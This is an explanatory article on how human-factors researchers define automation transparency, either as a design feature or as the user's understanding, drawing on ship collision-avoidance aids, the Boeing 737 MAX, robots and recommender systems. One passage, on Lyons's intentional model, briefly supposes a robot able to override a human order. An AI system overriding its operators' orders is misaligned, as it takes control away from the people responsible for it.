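# What "transparency" means in automation: a feature of the design or the user's understanding

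## What is automation transparency?

Automation transparency is a concept in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. It concerns what the person in charge of an automated system can find out about what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Automation here means a machine carrying out a function that a person used to perform. Researchers often call the machine an agent if it pursues goals with some independence. They disagree about what "transparency" means, as an example from navigation shows.

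A ship in open water is meeting another ship head-on. Its collision-avoidance system calculates that the two will pass too close and advises a turn of 12 degrees to starboard (right). The navigator must either accept the turn or refuse it and steer the ship herself. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues designed radar displays for a similar case in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (2023). The simplest version shows the planned track for the next eighteen minutes and the letters "GW", for "give way". A fuller version adds the reasons for the advice, marking the ship on a collision course in red and a second vessel that matters for the manoeuvre in orange, and showing where the navigator's own ship has room to turn. The fullest version adds the input data, including every vessel the system has detected and the state of its sensors.

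Definitions of transparency can be divided into design-feature definitions and comprehension definitions. Under a design-feature definition, transparency is information that a system discloses, whether or not anyone takes it in, so the system is transparent if the display shows the reason for the turn. Under a comprehension definition, the system is transparent if the navigator understands that reason. A navigator at the end of a long watch may look straight at the red symbol and miss its meaning, even though the display has disclosed the reason. A veteran may know at once why the proposed track bends to starboard after seeing nothing but the track.

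A single paper can use both senses within a few pages. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), a study of advice on avoiding collisions at sea, first describes transparency as the degree to which the operator can understand what the automation is doing and why. Shortly afterwards, it adopts a definition in which transparency "communicates information about the automated system".

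In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026), four experienced deck officers watched simulated ship encounters and accepted or declined the manoeuvre that a collision-avoidance system proposed. The screen compared the proposal with the original route and one alternative, and a line of text gave the proposal's advantage, such as a wider distance at the closest approach. All four officers accepted the first two proposals. Three declined the third, in an encounter with two oncoming ships, because they wanted to contact the other vessels and take an alternative that breaks a collision rule. Their stated reason suggests that they understood the system's logic and disagreed with it. But nobody tested their understanding, and the officers only rated how useful the explanations were for understanding the system.

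### Why the question arose

When automated flight controls first entered airline cockpits, well before ships had such systems, the researcher Earl Wiener watched crews at work. He found that they wanted to know what the automation was doing, why, how they had got into their current situation and what would come next. Barshi, Degani and colleagues recall those observations in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* and add that pilots still ask such questions.

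Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, attribute much of the trouble with automation to poor feedback. A person who does a job by hand can tell from the work itself how it is going, and automation can remove that information. When paper mills automated, the operators moved from the plant floor to control rooms and lost the vibrations, sounds and smells that many of them had relied on. The new displays did not always show what they needed to diagnose a fault.

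The cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground for a related reason. The ship lost its satellite positioning signal, and the navigation system switched to estimating position from speed and heading. The electronic chart kept showing the ship on its intended course while it drifted miles away. The crew followed the chart for more than 24 hours, despite lights on the shore and changes in the colour of the water that should have warned them of shoals. Lee and Seppelt suggest that the interface failed to support the crew's new task of checking the automation and to counteract the general tendency to rely too much on equipment that usually works. The accident can also be read as a technical malfunction in an otherwise sound system.

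Better equipment does not remove the difficulty. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a review of experiments, describes what researchers call the automation conundrum: the more reliable the automation, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and intervene effectively when needed. Skills also fade when operators don't use them. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 66 seafarers about a collision-avoidance assistant, in which respondents worried that officers would stop thinking for themselves and that juniors would never learn to judge traffic.

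People also rely on automation too little. Pharmer and colleagues report an earlier experiment in which students steered a simulated ship with an aid that gave correct advice 87% of the time. The students followed it 71% of the time. They followed it far more often when it told them to turn right, the preferred direction under the collision rules they had learned, than when it told them to turn left. When they followed the aid, they cleared the other ship by more than twice as much distance as when they didn't.

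Transparency seemed like a way to fix both problems. If operators could see what the automation was doing and why, they might catch its errors and stop rejecting its good advice.

### Interface, situation awareness, mental model and trust

The interface is the set of displays, sounds and controls through which the operator and the automation exchange information. On the navigator's bridge, it includes the radar picture, the text beside it and the control she uses to accept the turn. When she decides whether to accept it, her knowledge of the system comes from the interface or from what she learned beforehand.

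Situation awareness has three parts: perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. The definition comes from a 1995 paper by Mica Endsley and is now widely used. *Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (Hill, Kovesdi and colleagues, 2025), for example, builds it into its rules for the control room of Fermilab, the American particle accelerator laboratory. A ship's navigator perceives an echo on the radar, understands that it is a ship on a collision course and that her own ship must give way, and projects where both ships will be in six minutes. If she is supervising a collision-avoidance system, she needs the same three kinds of knowledge about that system, because she can understand the traffic without knowing what the system is about to do.

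A mental model is a person's internal account of how a system works, which she uses to explain and predict its behaviour. It lasts longer than her awareness of what is happening at a particular moment. A navigator who knows that the system depends on satellite positioning will be wary of its advice in waters where someone is jamming the signal, even if nothing on the screen has changed. Barshi and colleagues note that a user's model fades with time and lack of recent practice, and that fatigue and stress degrade it further. A user can therefore understand a system well one week and poorly the next, even if its display stays the same.

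Trust, in this literature, is the attitude that the automation will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. Lee and Seppelt call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can really do. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. The crew of the Royal Majesty trusted the chart too much, and the students who turned down good advice probably trusted the aid too little. Trust changes slowly, and often stays low for some time after a faulty system begins to work well. It can also depend on irrelevant things such as the colours and layout of the interface. A navigator may therefore come to trust an attractive display without learning anything from it about the system behind it, so her trust is a poor guide to how much she understands.

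### Seeing into and seeing through

The word "transparent" is also ambiguous in a way that is separate from whether it describes the design or the user's understanding. It can mean that something goes unnoticed, like the glass in a window, or that people can see how it works, as when citizens demand transparent government. Writers on technology have used the word in both senses.

Holtzblatt, Jones and Good (1988), in *Articulating the Experience of Transparency*, called a system transparent when its users stayed in the flow of their work and gave no attention to the software. They took their ideal, a tool that seems to disappear, from earlier writers. They sat with people working on computers at the time of the first desktop publishing systems. One man who produced data sheets had to leave the layout program, open a text editor, change his text and import it again whenever he wanted a major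 revision. The tool was not transparent to him because he kept having to think about it.

Human-factors researchers now use the term "seeing-through transparency" for automation so unobtrusive that the operator notices only the task. It suits the remote control of robots, where the operator should feel present at the robot's location and forget the equipment in between. Seeing-into transparency instead makes the automation's workings visible, so that the operator can tell what the machine is doing and why. Van de Merwe and colleagues use this second meaning in their review, as do most researchers in their field.

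Philosophers make nearly the same distinction. Andrada, Clowes and Smart, in *Varieties of Transparency*, distinguish reflective transparency, which is seeing into a system, from transparency-in-use, which is seeing through it. They quote Michael Wheeler's observation that each can occur without the other. For example, a broken device may be fully understandable but impossible to use smoothly, while a device that works so well that its user forgets it may have inner workings that are impossible to understand.

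The confusion continues. In the 2025 Fermilab guide, Hill and colleagues say a transparent interface should "feel like a direct link to the system", with nothing to distract from the task. They use "visibility" for the quick and accurate display of the system's state, which a designer trained in automation research would call transparency.

In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants* (2020), a report for the US Department of Energy, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe repeat a proposal from earlier work by Skraaning, Jamieson and colleagues to end the confusion between the two meanings by renaming seeing-into transparency "apparency". They credit the term to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978. The proposal is sensible but has had little success. Skraaning and colleagues themselves use "seeing-into transparency" through most of their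 report, and van de Merwe and colleagues say that "apparent" would be the better word before going back to "transparent".

The report also classifies designs as glass, black or translucent boxes. In a glass box, the operator can see how the automation works. The best-known scheme for building one is the SAT model, which sorts the information an agent discloses into three levels. In a black box, the operator sees only what goes in and what comes out. Skraaning and colleagues include two kinds of automation in this category. One is opaque because nobody can readily follow it, as with deep learning, in which software learns from data through many layers of calculation. The other is fully understood by its engineers, who hide its workings because it is robust enough for operators to ignore. The translucent box lies between glass and black, and gives limited but useful insight. Skraaning and colleagues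 drew this category from their reading in explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of artificial intelligence understandable to people, and they found no existing design method that belongs in it.

The boxes classify designs, but Skraaning and colleagues distinguish them by the operator's comprehension, which they grade as full, attainable or minimal. Pairing a glass box with full comprehension assumes that an operator who can see the workings will understand them, which the metaphor does not guarantee. They add one similar caution, that seeing the contents of the box does not give the operator control over them.

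### Two hidden systems

Hidden automation has saved lives, but in the Boeing 737 MAX it killed people. To fit larger, more efficient engines on an old and popular airframe, Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. This made it easier for a pilot to raise the nose too steeply after take-off and risk a stall. Boeing therefore added a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When a sensor registered too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS moved the stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. Boeing wanted the aircraft to handle like the earlier 737s that pilots already knew.

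Pilots were not supposed to notice MCAS. According to Skraaning and colleagues, Boeing at first considered a warning light for an MCAS failure, then combined it with the failure light of another system. Emails show that Boeing asked to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual and training material, and the regulator approved. Skraaning and colleagues describe this as a deliberate move from seeing-into to seeing-through transparency. That description is partly generous, because although the wish for familiar handling belongs to the seeing-through tradition, company minutes also recorded a warning that presenting MCAS as a new function might mean more certification and training.

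In October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 fed false readings to the MCAS program, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. The head of the Indonesian investigation said that the program relied on that single sensor and that neither the flight manual nor the crew's training mentioned MCAS, as PBS reported in *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*.

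Barshi and colleagues show how baffling the aircraft must have been to its pilots. Normally, if the stabiliser runs away and forces the nose down, the pilot can pull back on the control column, which triggers a switch under the floor that stops the motor. Boeing's design disabled that switch while MCAS was active, so pulling back stopped the motor if the autopilot was moving the stabiliser but not if MCAS was. An engineer with the diagrams could have predicted this behaviour completely, but it would have looked random to a pilot who could not tell which program was at work. The captain nevertheless corrected the trim through 21 MCAS activations. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

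Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019 after another sensor failure. The two accidents killed 346 people. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau, which assisted the Indonesian investigators, reports 189 deaths in the Lion Air crash, and the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau Preliminary Report* (2019) gives 157 for flight 302. Skraaning and colleagues mistakenly give the total as 364, probably by transposing two digits.

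Concealment explains only part of this. On the Lion Air flight, a stall warning and conflicting instrument readings had confused the crew before MCAS first activated. The Ethiopian crew, Barshi and colleagues write, supposedly knew about MCAS and had refreshed their training in how to disable it. A pilot may know that a system exists and still fail to recognise when it is acting. Boeing addressed both the pilots' understanding and the design. It announced new manuals and training, and it changed the program so that two sensors must agree before MCAS activates and the pilot can always override it with the control column.

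Electronic stability control in cars is equally hidden. When a car loses grip during braking or steering, the system compensates automatically without notifying the driver. Skraaning and colleagues credit it with saving thousands of lives worldwide each year and see little technical reason to show drivers how it works. They speculate that a hidden MCAS might also have been safe if it had used several sensors and the cockpit had not overloaded the pilots with alerts. They also cite an experiment in which seeing-into displays overloaded operators and distracted them from their main tasks. They know of no guidance on when designers should choose one approach over the other.

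The two cases suggest that hiding automation works as long as nobody has to step in. The driver whose car corrects a skid has no decision to make about the correction, but the collision-avoidance system leaves the turn to the navigator, who cannot judge its advice because she has no way to know what it is based on. Her problem is that she cannot see into the automation, and from here on "transparency" means seeing-into transparency.

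## What do researchers mean when they define transparency as a design feature?

If transparency is a design feature, an inspector could judge how transparent a ship's collision-avoidance system is with no crew aboard, by replaying a recorded encounter and checking the screen against a list of what it should show. Researchers who define transparency this way differ mainly over what belongs on the list.

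### The design principle

A broad version of the list comes from research on nuclear power plants. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, describe transparency as a long-held design principle that the operator should be able to observe the automation's responsibilities, capabilities, goals, activities and effects directly in the interface. On the navigator's bridge, the system's responsibility might be to watch for collisions and propose turns while she keeps control of the helm. Its capabilities might include tracking large ships by radar but not small wooden boats. Its goal is to pass the oncoming ship at a safe distance, its activity is calculating the turn, and the effect of the turn is a new course and a wider gap between the ships.

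All five items are about the display. Skraaning and Jamieson list better understanding as an anticipated benefit of the principle, along with more appropriate trust, more effective reliance and greater user satisfaction.

The wording doesn't make clear how much a display must show. The list uses "and/or", so a designer could claim to follow the principle after showing only some of the items. A year later, Skraaning and colleagues added the automation's inner workings and its performance to the list, and explained that they update the definition as they meet new expectations in the literature.

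The principle applies to simple equipment as well as to agents. In two experiments with licensed crews in a full-scale plant simulator, Skraaning and Jamieson applied it to the automation of single components, such as controllers and the interlocks that block unsafe actions. In another, they applied it to software that carries out whole operating procedures, which they gave its own displays. The expected benefits appeared only with the component automation.

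### Three levels of information

A plain list gives a designer little help in choosing what to show at a given moment. The SAT model sorts the information by the kind of awareness it supports. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report by Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), proposed the model for the robots and planning software that soldiers supervise, and defined transparency as a quality of the interface. Skraaning and colleagues credit the model to the Air Force Research Laboratory, but the founding report is the Army's. They also describe a later study as an Air Force report, although they list the Army laboratory as its publisher in their references.

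The three levels follow Endsley's three parts of situation awareness, and Chen and colleagues asked what information about the agent would support each part.

They also drew on a framework from computer science that describes an agent by its beliefs, desires and intentions. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for the Australian defence department's research organisation, defines beliefs as the information the agent holds about the world, desires as the goals it has to achieve, and intentions as the goals it has committed to. For the collision-avoidance system, a belief might be that a ship is four miles ahead on an opposite course, the desires might be to keep clear and to arrive on time, and the intention might be to keep clear by turning now.

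John Lee's work on trust recommends showing the operator the automation's purpose, process and performance. Purpose is what the designers built it for. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the task. Performance is what it can do and how reliably, including its record so far. Lee wanted this information in a simplified graphical form so that it would not overwhelm the operator.

Level 1 shows the operator the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. For the navigator, a level 1 display would show that the system is working normally, that it aims to pass the oncoming ship a mile off, and that it proposes a turn of 12 degrees to starboard. Chen and colleagues describe a control screen for unmanned vehicles that draws a possible route as a dashed line, which becomes solid once the operator confirms the plan. The navigator's chart could show her new track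 in the same way.

Level 2 gives the agent's reasons, including the constraints it considered and the trade-offs between alternatives. The chart could mark the oncoming ship in red and shade the shallow water to port, and a line of text could explain that slowing down would not open a wide enough gap. In an example that Chen and colleagues take from other designers, a vehicle's icon is larger the sooner the vehicle can reach the target, and faint if the vehicle lacks the right equipment. An operator who wonders why the agent passed over the nearest vehicle can see from its faint icon that it lacks the right equipment.

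Level 3 covers what the operator should expect to happen, including the chances of success and the uncertainty in the forecast. The navigator would see the predicted distance at closest approach and the time when she could return to her original course. The chart could show the other ship's future path as a band that widens with time, since nobody can be sure that it will turn too. A colour code could warn her that heavy rain has made the radar readings less reliable.

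In Endsley's theory, each level of awareness builds on the one below. Chen and colleagues don't claim this for transparency, and treat their levels as different aspects that an operator may not always need together. If the navigator had two minutes to act, she might manage with the proposed track from level 1 and the predicted distance from level 3. Experimenters have nevertheless tended to treat the levels as cumulative. In the studies that Bhaskara reviewed, a display with "higher" transparency typically kept everything from the lower levels and added more information.

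### Information in both directions

Sometimes the operator has information that the system lacks. Suppose the system proposes an unusually wide turn to stay clear of a fishing boat, and the navigator has just heard on the radio that the boat is leaving the area. If the display shows that the boat is the reason for the turn, she can see that the plan is out of date. It would also help if she could tell the system to ignore the boat and recalculate.

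Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, expanded the SAT model to cover exchanges between the operator and the agent. They argued that agents were turning from tools into teammates, and that the operator should be able to correct the agent's goals, reasoning or predictions. They called the result the Dynamic SAT model, because a change at one level alters the others. In their example, an autonomous vehicle heading for a road sign gets stuck in a mud puddle. Its prediction has failed, so it adopts the new goal of getting free, and its reasoning and predictions change too. A display that showed the new goal with the old prediction would mislead the operator.

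The expanded model also includes what the agent has inferred about the people around it. One of the Army projects behind the model simulated a small robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad. The robot's screen showed what it had inferred the soldiers were doing, which Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues called an initial step towards two-way transparency.

All this stretches the definition. A button that removes the fishing boat from the calculation gives the navigator no information, so it is better described as a control. The operator must also disclose her own intentions, whereas the original model covered only what an interface showed her.

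*Being Transparent about Transparency* (Lyons, 2013) included the human side in the definition a year before the SAT model appeared. Lyons thought researchers had defined transparency too narrowly, as explanations of a robot's behaviour. His scheme has two parts. Robot-to-human transparency covers what the system should present to its users about the robot and its surroundings, and robot-of-human transparency covers the information the system has about them. Lyons divides each part into "models", or bodies of information.

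The robot-to-human part has four:

- The intentional model covers why people built the robot and the broad rules it follows. If it can override a human order, users should learn that this is possible, and when and why it might happen. The navigator would need to know whether the system only advises or can also take the helm.
- The task model covers the robot's current goal, its progress, its capabilities and its errors. Lyons imagines a rescue robot hovering over one spot. The hovering makes sense if the operator can see that the robot is checking a victim for signs of life, but suggests a fault if it should be flying back to base.
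- The analytical model covers how the robot reaches its decisions. One that locates emergencies by combining satellite images with ground sensors becomes less dependable if someone has compromised the sensors. An operator who knows about the method can then take more manual control.
- The environment model covers terrain, weather, threats and time limits. A robot may climb to escape hostile fire and lose sensor accuracy at the greater height, and its operator should then rely on its readings less.

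Lyons's models do not correspond exactly to the SAT levels. The analytical model is close to level 2, but the task model ranges from the current goal (level 1) to the likelihood of error (level 3). The intentional model covers much more than the current goal, and much of it would not belong on a radar screen during an encounter. Lyons expects people to learn some of it in training.

The robot-of-human part has two models. The teamwork model shows how tasks are divided between the person and the machine, and how much independence the machine currently has. The human state model shows what the system has detected about the person's workload, emotions and physical condition. For example, a system on a ship's bridge that monitored the navigator for fatigue would have to show her that it had classed her as tired, especially if it was about to sound an alarm or take over the steering. She could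 then object if it was wrong.

### How much to disclose

A designer who tried to display everything in Lyons's models and all three SAT levels could fill several screens. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) offers a way to choose what to show. It starts with the points in a task where the person and the robot depend on each other, and derives three requirements from them: observability, predictability and directability.

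Observability means that each team member, human or robot, makes the relevant parts of their status visible to the others, along with what they know about the team, the task and the surroundings. Predictability means that each member acts consistently enough for the others to plan around their actions. Directability means that each member can direct the others and take direction from them, whether through an order, a suggestion or a warning.

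Some dependencies are unavoidable, such as when a load weighs more than the 50 pounds a robot can lift. Others are opportunities, such as when a colleague mentions that it has started to rain. To find both kinds, the designer breaks the task into steps, lists what each step requires, and marks in colour who can do it, how reliably, and who could help. In one example, a robot cannot always recognise a coffee mug, so a person can make it more reliable by helping to identify the mug.

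The same analysis would work on the bridge. If the radar sometimes misses small boats and the navigator can spot them through the window, she needs to see which boats the system is tracking so that she can notice a missing one, but she does not need to see the formula that filters the radar signal. Johnson and colleagues tell designers to disclose enough to support the dependencies they have found, and warn that too much information can be as harmful as too little.

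*Transparent Communications for Effective Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Chen, 2021) lists this scheme as a transparency framework beside SAT and Lyons's models. The scheme only partly fits that description, because directability concerns control and predictability may not require a display. For example, a navigator can anticipate a system that always turns to starboard, even if the screen is blank. Observability is mostly disclosure, although Johnson and colleagues also include the ability to interpret signals, which depends on the person receiving them.

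### Reasons for defining transparency this way

Transparency defined as a design feature can be written as a requirement that an engineer can meet and an inspector can check, such as "The display must show the predicted distance at the closest approach." An engineer can't guarantee that the navigator will understand the manoeuvre, because that depends partly on things the engineer doesn't control, such as her training, her fatigue and whatever else is happening on the bridge.

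This definition also helps experimenters, who can set a display's transparency in advance because it does not depend on how participants respond. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, who call transparency a design principle, had 34 navigators interpret information from a collision-avoidance system in sixteen traffic situations. The situations had two levels of complexity, and the displays had four levels of transparency, which differed in the amount and type of information. The researchers measured situation awareness, mental workload and task performance.

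Defining transparency as a design feature also lets researchers test its effects, such as whether it improves understanding. If transparency meant understanding, people would by definition understand a more transparent system better, and no experiment could show otherwise. In *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration*, Li, Chiossi and colleagues (2025) explicitly treat transparency as a property that designers control. They say that it does not guarantee situation awareness, which also depends on timing, attention and the demands of the task.

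Trust can be tested in the same way. Chen and colleagues hope that transparency will lead operators to accept the agent's advice more often when it is right and reject it more often when it is wrong. They do not expect trust to rise with transparency, because an operator who learns that a system is unreliable ought to trust it less.

### More information or better information

A display can disclose a lot of information in a form that few people can use. Chen and colleagues discuss an icon that combines five kinds of evidence about risk and trust in one small symbol made of coloured panels. They warn that users would have to remember too many combinations, and that two different states might look almost the same. Someone who judged transparency only by counting the items displayed would still rate the icon as highly transparent.

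Two displays can also present the same facts on different scales and affect people's judgement differently. Chen and colleagues give the example of a probability of success that rises from 0.95 to 0.99. The change looks slight as a probability, but expressed as odds it goes from 19:1 to 99:1 and looks like a fivefold increase. A definition based only on which facts appear is therefore not enough to distinguish a good display from a bad one.

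Li and colleagues define transparency as what the agent communicates. Designers decide separately when and how to communicate it, for instance by sight, sound or touch. This keeps the definition clear, but it also means that a system with an unreadable screen may still count as transparent.

Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues respond to the worry about the quantity of information with an experiment in which an agent advised on a convoy's route. The shortest message only recommended a change. A fuller one added the reason, such as dense fog ahead, and the fullest also gave the age of the information, such as one hour. When participants knew little about the alternative route, they made worse decisions with the fullest message than with the one that left out the information's age. The researchers suggest that the age was ambiguous and that clearer information may have had a different effect. This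 explanation is plausible, since hour-old fog may or may not have lifted, but if it is right, the amount of information is a poor measure of its value. The researchers also propose that two-way communication could prevent overload by letting people specify what they need, but they left testing this to a future study.

### Same level, different contents

The criticism that different teams put different things at the same SAT level is harder to answer. Bhaskara compared five studies by sorting their displays into common grades, though not all of the studies used the SAT levels. In each study, the displays in the lowest grade showed only a basic plan or basic information. The table lists what the experimenters added in the higher grades.

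| Task in the experiment | Added at medium transparency | Added at high transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a route for a team of soldiers | Text and a bar graph of the agent's reasons | Effect of each route on total resources used |
| Choosing a plan for unmanned vehicles | Speed, coverage and other factors behind the advice | Uncertainties, such as the effect of fog on speed |
| Choosing a plan for unmanned vehicles, in a later version | Weight the agent gave to time, fuel, capability and sensors | Predicted success of each plan |
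| Monitoring a supply robot | An icon for the robot's reason | Predicted cost in resources |
| Guiding a convoy | Cause of the proposed change, such as fog | Age of the information |

The medium displays all give reasons, but a two-word fog warning explains much less than a set of weighted factors. The high displays have less in common. Several contain forecasts, while the convoy display adds a detail about the evidence, which Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues count as more level 2 information. Uncertainty is part of level 3 in the original model and in one of the vehicle studies, but it is a separate step above the other forecasts in the later version of the model and in the supply-robot study.

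The assignment of information to levels can also be inconsistent within a single design. The supply robot's level 1 display included the strongest current influence on its reasoning, and the level 2 display added the top "motivator" behind its actions. It is hard to see why the first is basic information and the second an explanation. The founding report lists past performance under both level 2 and level 3. Li and colleagues, who take their levels directly from Endsley, put goals at level 2 and planned actions at level 3, whereas Chen and colleagues put both at level 1.

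Carelessness probably explains only part of this. The track on the navigator's chart is level 1 information because it shows what the system proposes to do, but it is also a projection because it shows where the ship will be in ten minutes. Many useful displays fit more than one of the model's levels, and the model has no rule for classifying them.

Skraaning and colleagues found such inconsistencies within individual designs and between designs from the laboratory that created the model. They argue that these inconsistencies undermine attempts to test the model. If a level 2 display fails to help operators, the model may be wrong, or the display may not have been a proper level 2 display. They judged it premature to accept SAT as a validated framework.

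In her 2021 presentation, Chen defends the model by reporting that operators perform better as transparency increases, without a significant rise in workload. These results do not settle what the levels contain, and Chen lists the information requirements for different kinds of user among the unsolved problems. She also cites Skraaning and Jamieson on the open question of workload.

The founding report offers a better defence, because Chen and colleagues presented the levels as kinds of information, expected needs to vary with the situation, and asked other researchers to compare designs and compile guidelines. On this view, a convoy display should mention fog, a vehicle planner should mention fuel, and their level 2 screens should not be expected to match. This explains why designs show different facts at the same level, but not why the same kind of fact, such as a goal or an uncertainty,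 appears at different levels in different designs. Until researchers agree on where each kind of fact belongs, anyone comparing two "level 2" studies has to check what the screens showed.

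## What do researchers mean when they define transparency as the user's understanding?

Some researchers define transparency by what the user ends up knowing, because even a full record of what was on the screen does not show whether anybody understood it. By this definition, an inspector judging the collision-avoidance system would have to question the navigator.

### Explaining a robot's surprises

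When a delivery robot stops in a hospital corridor for no visible reason, a nurse may blame the robot, a colleague who got in its way, or herself. In *Who Should I Blame?*, Kim and Hinds (2006) drew on observations of such a robot and then ran an experiment on how people assign credit and blame. They tested four combinations of robot autonomy and transparency.

People gave the robot more credit and blame when it was more autonomous, and gave themselves and other participants less. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, a later paper, reports that they did so even if the autonomous behaviour contributed nothing directly to the task. When the robot was transparent, people blamed other participants less but did not blame the robot less. Transparency reduced blame more when the robot was more autonomous.

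Lyons describes transparency in Kim and Hinds's experiment as the user's understanding of why the robot behaved unexpectedly. Kim and Hinds call the robot transparent in their abstract when it explains its behaviour. The two descriptions differ when a participant hears the explanation but doesn't understand it. The drop in blame suggests that some participants understood it, since a person who knows why a robot stopped has less reason to suspect a colleague. But blame is only an indirect sign of understanding, and a robot that explains itself might make people more forgiving because it seems competent.

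Lyons also reports the result differently, as more blame for the robot and less for others. He may have combined two effects, because in the original abstract the extra blame for the robot was associated with autonomy.

He uses the term in both senses. Most of his scheme lists what a system should present, but at one point he equates transparency with "accurate perceptions of the robot's ability, intent, and situational constraints", and perceptions belong to the user. He also cites 2009 work by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands in which, on his reading, transparency meant understanding how reliable a system is.

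### Understandability and predictability

The SAT model draws on Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness. Her 2003 book with Bolte and Jones describes transparency in terms of a system's "understandability and predictability". *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), which reports an experiment with an automated adviser, quotes this phrase.

The navigator understands the system's advice if she can tell why it recommends the turn. She can predict the system when she can tell what it will recommend if the other ship turns too. After a hundred encounters, she may know that it nearly always recommends turning to starboard but have no idea why. Or she may know exactly which factors it weighs but be unable to work out in her head whether it will recommend a turn of 12 degrees or 20.

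"Understandability" is a weaker requirement than understanding, because a system can be understandable even if the officer on watch fails to understand it on a given night. Endsley's wording therefore still describes the system, although the only way to find out whether a system fits that description is to test it with people.

Including predictability in the definition changes what counts as transparency. In the 2024 experiment, the adviser recommended one of two uninhabited vehicles for a mission. Some participants also saw a label rating the adviser's confidence in its advice as "somewhat" or "highly" confident. The experimenters thought these labels could make the adviser's errors more predictable, but they treated confidence as separate from transparency, which in their design covered the adviser's goals, reasoning and projections. Under Endsley's wording, a label that helped users predict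 errors would add to transparency.

### Assessing transparency through users

Hellmann, Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler (2022) take a firmer position in *Development of an Instrument for Measuring Users’ Perception of Transparency*, a paper on recommender systems, the software that suggests films, products or hotels. They object that people often discuss transparency as if it were an objective property. In their view, a system becomes transparent only if its users can understand the information it gives about itself and evaluate that information against their own goals. They conclude that researchers can assess how transparent a system is to its users only by measuring what those users perceive and understand.

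These researchers base their argument on users' mental models. A user forms a model of a recommender from preconceptions, experience with similar systems and use of the recommender itself. If the model is wrong, she may not know how to get what she wants, or the results may surprise her. Suppose a father plays lullabies on a music service one evening and it recommends children's songs for a month. He may not see the connection, and if he does, he may not know how to stop the recommendations. A page describing the algorithm would help him only if it corrected his model.

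In interviews, Hellmann and colleagues asked six people to explain how recommenders work and to sketch the process, then used the answers to help write a questionnaire. Next, 171 people each browsed one of five services, including Amazon, Netflix and Spotify, and responded to the draft. Thirteen statements remained after statistical selection. They cover the data the system uses, how it works, why its suggestions suit the user, and what the user could do to change them.

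Several of the questionnaire's statements begin "I understood", but four begin "The system provided information". A user could agree with all four without understanding any of the information. So even though the questionnaire is built on the principle that transparency depends on users, it relies partly on defining transparency as a feature of the design.

The researchers also did not check the answers against the facts. They note that the services gave users no access to the data behind the recommendations, so anyone who agreed that it was clear what data the system used must have learned this elsewhere, inferred it or guessed.

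### Being right and feeling informed

"Understanding" can mean actual understanding, which is how much a user gets right when tested on the system, or perceived transparency, which is how transparent or understandable the user says the system is. Liu (2024), in *Transparency Assessment of Automated Vehicle Human-Machine Interface*, takes an example from research on computer code by Scalabrino and colleagues. Programmers first said whether they understood a piece of code. Those who said yes then answered questions about it, which could show that they had not understood it.

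Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach (2026), in *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales*, describe two kinds of understanding. They give the example of a smart oven that switches itself off during cooking, perhaps because it detected a fire risk, a sensor failed, or it misread the household's routine. They define "actual transparency" as an adequate mental model of the technology's state and functioning, which would let a cook know why the oven switched off. Their main definition, however, is that users have the information they want, especially about what the technology is doing, how it reaches its results and why. By this definition, the oven is transparent to a cook who wrongly believes it detected a fire risk and doesn't want to know more.

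The researchers chose to measure perceived transparency, using a questionnaire about how much transparency users need and how much they perceive. They say the questionnaire can't establish whether a technology is actually transparent, which would take something like a test of users' knowledge.

Hein and colleagues' reasons for this definition come from user-experience research, which studies how people perceive the products they use. Trust, satisfaction and willingness to use a product depend on the user's impression of it, so a manufacturer whose customers feel uninformed may lose sales. More information isn't always better, however. A cook given full details of an oven's sensors might feel overwhelmed, so Hein and colleagues define the ideal as all the information the user wants, which may be much less than all the information available. Designers can check whether a product falls short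 of this ideal by comparing how much information users need with how much they feel they get.

Researchers who define transparency as the user's understanding acknowledge a drawback. People who misunderstand a technology may not notice that they are missing information, so they may not ask for more when a company tests the product on them. They may also dislike the manuals and tutorials that would correct their mistake.

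Hein and colleagues quote a stronger claim by Shin and Park (2019), that transparency cannot be measured as a feature of algorithms because it involves "subjective dimensions that can be experienced and perceived by users". This is a good reason to study users, but it doesn't justify studying only their impressions, because researchers can also test what users understand, just as an optician can test a person's eyesight.

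The questionnaire in *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) likewise measures perceived transparency. The experimenters varied how explainable, legible and predictable a robot's behaviour was, and each affected some part of the ratings. They concluded that researchers should distinguish these qualities of the robot from the transparency people perceive in it.

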